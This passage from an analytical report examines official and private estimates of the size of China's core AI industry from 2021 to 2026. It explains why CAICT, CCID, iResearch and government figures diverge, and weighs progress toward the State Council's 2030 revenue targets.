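| 2021 | about 430 | implied by CAICT's growth rate for 2022 | – |
| 2022 | 508 | CAICT | – |
| 2023 | 578.4 | unnamed report, consistent with CAICT's 2022 figure | – |
| 2024 | 907.9 | CAICT | – |
| 2025 | above 1,200 | CAICT, then MIIT | above 400 |
| First half of 2026 | above 750 | MIIT | – |
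| 2030 | – | – | above 1,000 |

In mid-December 2025, People's Daily's *今年人工智能核心产业规模有望超万亿元* (2025) reported CAICT's preliminary estimate that the core industry would exceed 1.2 trillion yuan that year. Less than two weeks later, a figure of more than 1 trillion was given at MIIT's annual conference, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). In March 2026, the minister, Li Lecheng, raised this to more than 1.2 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). None of these reports describes a separate calculation by the ministry, so it was probably repeating CAICT's estimate.

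On 2 December 2026, Wei Wei, the head of MIIT's science and technology department, still cited the figure of 1.2 trillion yuan, along with a newer count of more than 6,600 AI companies (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan*, 2026). A week earlier, his deputy, Yao Jia, had estimated more than 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026 (Wang and Cao, *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元*, 2026). Doubling that gives 1.5 trillion yuan for the year, but Yao gave no figure for the first half of 2025, so the current pace of growth is hard to judge.

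### What the total includes

CAICT divides the core industry into infrastructure, models and frameworks, and applications. A government guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), uses similar layers, with computing power, algorithms and data at the base. Frameworks are software tools for building models, and the application layer is the use of AI in particular industries.

TechNode reported the 2024 revenue of each part of the industry, using CAICT's breakdown. For 2025, China Daily reported each part's share of the total and its growth rate. Applying those growth rates to the 2024 figures gives an estimate of each part's 2025 revenue in yuan.

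| Part of the industry | 2024 (billion yuan) | Growth in 2025 | Implied 2025 figure (billion yuan) | Share CAICT gives for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 309.9 | 59% | about 493 | 38% |
| Models and frameworks | 31.5 | 189% | about 91 | 7% |
| Applications | 566.5 | 22% | about 691 | 55% |
| Total | 907.9 | 40% | about 1,275 | 100% |

The implied figures match CAICT's shares to within about a percentage point, and they add up to the 40% growth that CAICT reported. CAICT therefore seems to have counted 2024 and 2025 the same way, and its total for 2025 is probably closer to 1.27 trillion yuan than 1.2 trillion.

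Models and frameworks, which include large language models, came to about 90 billion yuan ($13 billion). This segment nearly tripled in a year but is still only about 7% of the industry's total of roughly 1.2 trillion yuan. Infrastructure accounted for about half of the industry's growth in 2025. Some of that growth is double counted, since cloud companies buy AI servers and then sell computing time on them.

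Applications make up more than half of the total. TechNode attributed their growth in 2024 to AI-powered smartphones, computers and connected vehicles, so CAICT evidently counts at least some of the value of such products as part of the core industry. The 2017 plan did not make clear whether they should be included.

The industry total depends heavily on whether CAICT counts a phone's full price or only the part attributable to AI, which neither news report specifies. Wei said shipments of "intelligent terminals", including AI phones and computers, exceeded 100 million in the first half of 2026. At an assumed average price of 3,000 yuan, they would have sold for 300 billion yuan. If applications still made up 55% of the core industry, that would be nearly three quarters of application revenue for the half-year.

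Without applications, the core industry came to about 341 billion yuan in 2024 and 584 billion in 2025. These figures are a rough estimate of the core industry on Ding's narrower reading of the plan, which left out smart vehicles, wearables and robots. They are probably too low, because that reading would also include some application software. The 2025 figure is well above the target for that year but below the 1 trillion yuan target for 2030, which the industry would roughly reach in 2026 if it grew again at the 2025 rate.

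### The jump between 2023 and 2024

The published figures rise by 57%, from 578.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 907.9 billion in 2024. Yet CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) puts growth in 2024 at only 24%, which implies a 2023 figure of about 730 billion. The growth rates that TechNode reported for the three parts (54%, 18% and 13%) give almost the same 2023 figure.

*Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) attributes the 578.4 billion yuan figure to a report released at an expo in Tianjin, but does not name the report's compiler. The report gave growth of 13.9%, which implies 508 billion for 2022, the same as CAICT's figure. Either CAICT produced both numbers or someone else built on CAICT's 2022 figure. CAICT's later figures imply a 2023 total about 150 billion higher than 578.4 billion. In those later figures, applications alone came to about 500 billion in 2023,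 nearly as much as CAICT's earlier figure for the entire core industry in 2022.

Several other figures for 2024 seem to continue the older count. In April 2025 CCID, another institute under MIIT, put the industry above 700 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *What does China's $96b AI industry mean for the world?* (2025). The China Internet Network Information Center gave the same figure that July, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025). An increase from 578.4 billion to 700 billion yuan is 21%, which fits the "over 20 percent" growth both organisations reported. But both also said that growth had exceeded 20% for several years, which does not fit the 18% and 13.9% reported for 2022 and 2023.

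Beijing's city government used a similar national total. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) valued the capital's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and called this half the national total, which implies a national total of about 700 billion. Beijing's share would be 39% if CAICT's national figure of 907.9 billion were used instead. Six months earlier, Beijing Municipal Government's *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024) had given an expected total for the city of just over 300 billion.

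As late as March 2025, Xinmin Weekly's *人工智能产业，大爆发* (2025) gave an even lower national figure for the core industry, nearly 600 billion yuan at the end of 2024. This was probably the 2023 figure with a new date. A reader in 2025 could therefore have seen totals for 2024 of nearly 600 billion, more than 700 billion and more than 900 billion yuan.

The most likely explanation is that CAICT widened its definition in 2025, perhaps to include more AI devices. It may instead have kept its definition and found more companies that met it. CAICT counted more than 5,300 AI companies in September 2025, according to Hunan Provincial Government's *China's AI Industry Thrives with Over 5,300 Enterprises* (2025), and more than 6,000 by the end of the year. 700 AI companies are unlikely to have been founded in three months, so some of them probably existed before the September count.

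The change in counting makes less difference to the 2030 target than its size suggests. Applying CAICT's growth rates for 2024 and 2025 to the old figure of 578.4 billion yuan gives almost exactly 1 trillion for 2025. Applying the 2025 rate to CCID's 700 billion for 2024 gives 980 billion. Both calculations assume that the products in the older count grew as fast as those in the newer one. If they did, China was at about the target level at the end of 2025 by the older count, and more than a quarter above it by the newer one.

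### Wider and narrower counts

In April 2026, CCID put the 2025 revenue of China's "AI core sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan, up from 2.0 trillion in 2023 (Ma, 2026, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*). That is about four times the 2025 figure from CAICT, an institute under the same ministry.

The two institutes almost certainly measured different things. Ma also calls CCID's category "core industries for smart economy, or core industries powered by artificial intelligence", which could include industries that merely use AI heavily, though Ma does not list them. The best evidence that the gap comes from definitions is CCID's own earlier figure of just over 700 billion for 2024. The AI industry cannot have shrunk from 2.0 trillion in 2023 to about 700 billion in 2024 and then grown to 4.77 trillion a year later, so CCID must have switched to a much wider category while keeping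 the word "core".

Market researchers have produced much lower totals. iResearch's *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022) put the industry at nearly 200 billion yuan in 2021, less than half the 430 billion implied by CAICT's figures. The firm tracks markets for particular technologies, such as computer vision, conversational AI and machine learning. It relies on interviews with industry experts, desk research and investment data, according to a later edition, *中国人工智能产业研究报告（VI）* (Wang and Li, 2024).

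Of all these counts, iResearch's is the closest to the path the State Council set in 2017. Growth of 22% a year from the 2020 target would have brought the core industry to about 183 billion yuan in 2021. In early 2021 Xinhua reported iResearch's forecast of more than 450 billion yuan for 2025, compared with the plan's target of 400 billion for that year. The plan's targets look like reasonable forecasts on iResearch's count, whereas CAICT's figures make them look very easy. But iResearch's forecast predates ChatGPT by almost two years, and the actual 2025 total on its definition may have been much higher.

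### Work on a common definition

These differences persist partly because China had no agreed statistical definition of the AI industry when the State Council set its targets, or for years afterwards. *人工智能统计与核算问题研究* (Peng, Peng and Chen, 2022) found no common standard for AI accounting in China or internationally. Official surveys covered very few AI products, and the paper listed private firms such as iResearch among the main alternatives.

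Peng and colleagues proposed their own classification, matched to the codes that Chinese statisticians use for every industry. Only eight of the detailed codes they selected belong wholly to AI, among them industrial robots, wearable devices, drones and smart in-vehicle equipment. They marked the rest, including chip manufacturing and application software, as only partly AI, which makes the industry's size hard to measure. A statistician can look up the sales of industrial robot makers but has to estimate what fraction of the chip industry's sales to count, and a small change in that fraction could change the total by a lot.

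The labels also differ between schemes. Peng and colleagues would put smart devices in a "product" layer and reserve "application" for traditional industries that use AI, such as farming, hospitals and banks. They left those industries out of their AI industry total. CAICT's application layer includes at least some devices, so two researchers could both exclude "applications" and still get very different totals.

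Counts of AI companies also differ. The Shenzhen association counted 6,425 AI-related companies at the end of 2020, while Xiao cited just over 3,000 in June 2022.

CAICT has since led the drafting of two industry standards, one defining the AI sector and the other explaining how to identify an AI company. China Daily reported in 2026 that they were meant to give statisticians, policymakers and businesses a common basis. If government bodies adopt them, future totals should be easier to compare. The standards could also create another break in the series unless CAICT recalculates the earlier years.

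### Why the totals are not shares of GDP

These totals cannot be expressed as shares of GDP, however the industry is defined, because they measure revenue, while GDP measures value added. China Banking News described CAICT's figure of 508 billion yuan for 2022 as "added value", but this is probably a mistranslation, because CAICT's own term is 规模 ("scale"), which the State Council also used.

China publishes a true GDP share for a broader group of industries, the core industries of the digital economy. Their value added in 2024 was 14.09 trillion yuan, or 10.5% of GDP, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025). Peng and colleagues proposed a similar calculation for AI, in a "satellite account" that would supplement the national accounts. In 2022 they knew of no official statistical agency, in China or elsewhere,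 that had compiled one for AI.

CAICT's 1.27 trillion yuan of AI industry revenue is equal to 0.9% of GDP, but a rough conversion to value added gives about 0.4%. CCID's figures imply that China's digital industries had revenue of about 35 trillion yuan in 2025, and the statistics bureau's value-added figure for digital industries in 2024 is about 40% of that. At the same ratio, the AI revenue would contain about 500 billion yuan of value added. This is only an illustration, because the two digital totals may not cover the same industries and AI companies may not be typical.

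### Progress on the 10 trillion yuan target

The target for related industries is much harder to check. Zheng Shanjie, the head of the planning agency, restated the 2030 target in March 2026, but neither Xinhua's report of the remarks nor MIIT's announcements about the core industry include a current total for related industries. The closest thing to an official progress report is China Daily's report that the output of AI-related sectors, including chip manufacturing and in-vehicle intelligent equipment, grew by more than 30% in the first half of 2026. Without a starting level, that growth rate cannot show how far China is from 10 trillion yuan.

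Yan's 2024 article gives a figure above the target, a "market size" of around 14.4 trillion yuan. The figure comes directly after the share of companies using generative AI, but it cannot plausibly be sales of generative AI in 2023, because it is more than a tenth of China's GDP and about 25 times the article's figure for the core industry. It may be a garbled estimate of AI's wider economic effect.

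CCID's wide count is a better candidate. Its 4.77 trillion yuan for 2025 is just below the plan's target of 5 trillion for related industries that year, and its forecast of 12.6 trillion for 2030 is above the target of 10 trillion. If CCID's category were the same as the plan's "related industries", China would have narrowly missed the 2025 target and would need growth of 16% a year to meet the 2030 target, compared with the roughly 21% that CCID forecasts.

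But CCID calls these industries "core", and Ma's article does not connect them to the 2017 plan, so the similar size may be a coincidence. The plan's wording is also ambiguous. If the 10 trillion yuan means extra sales due to AI, revenue totals alone cannot show whether the target is met, because someone would have to estimate what the related industries would have sold without AI.
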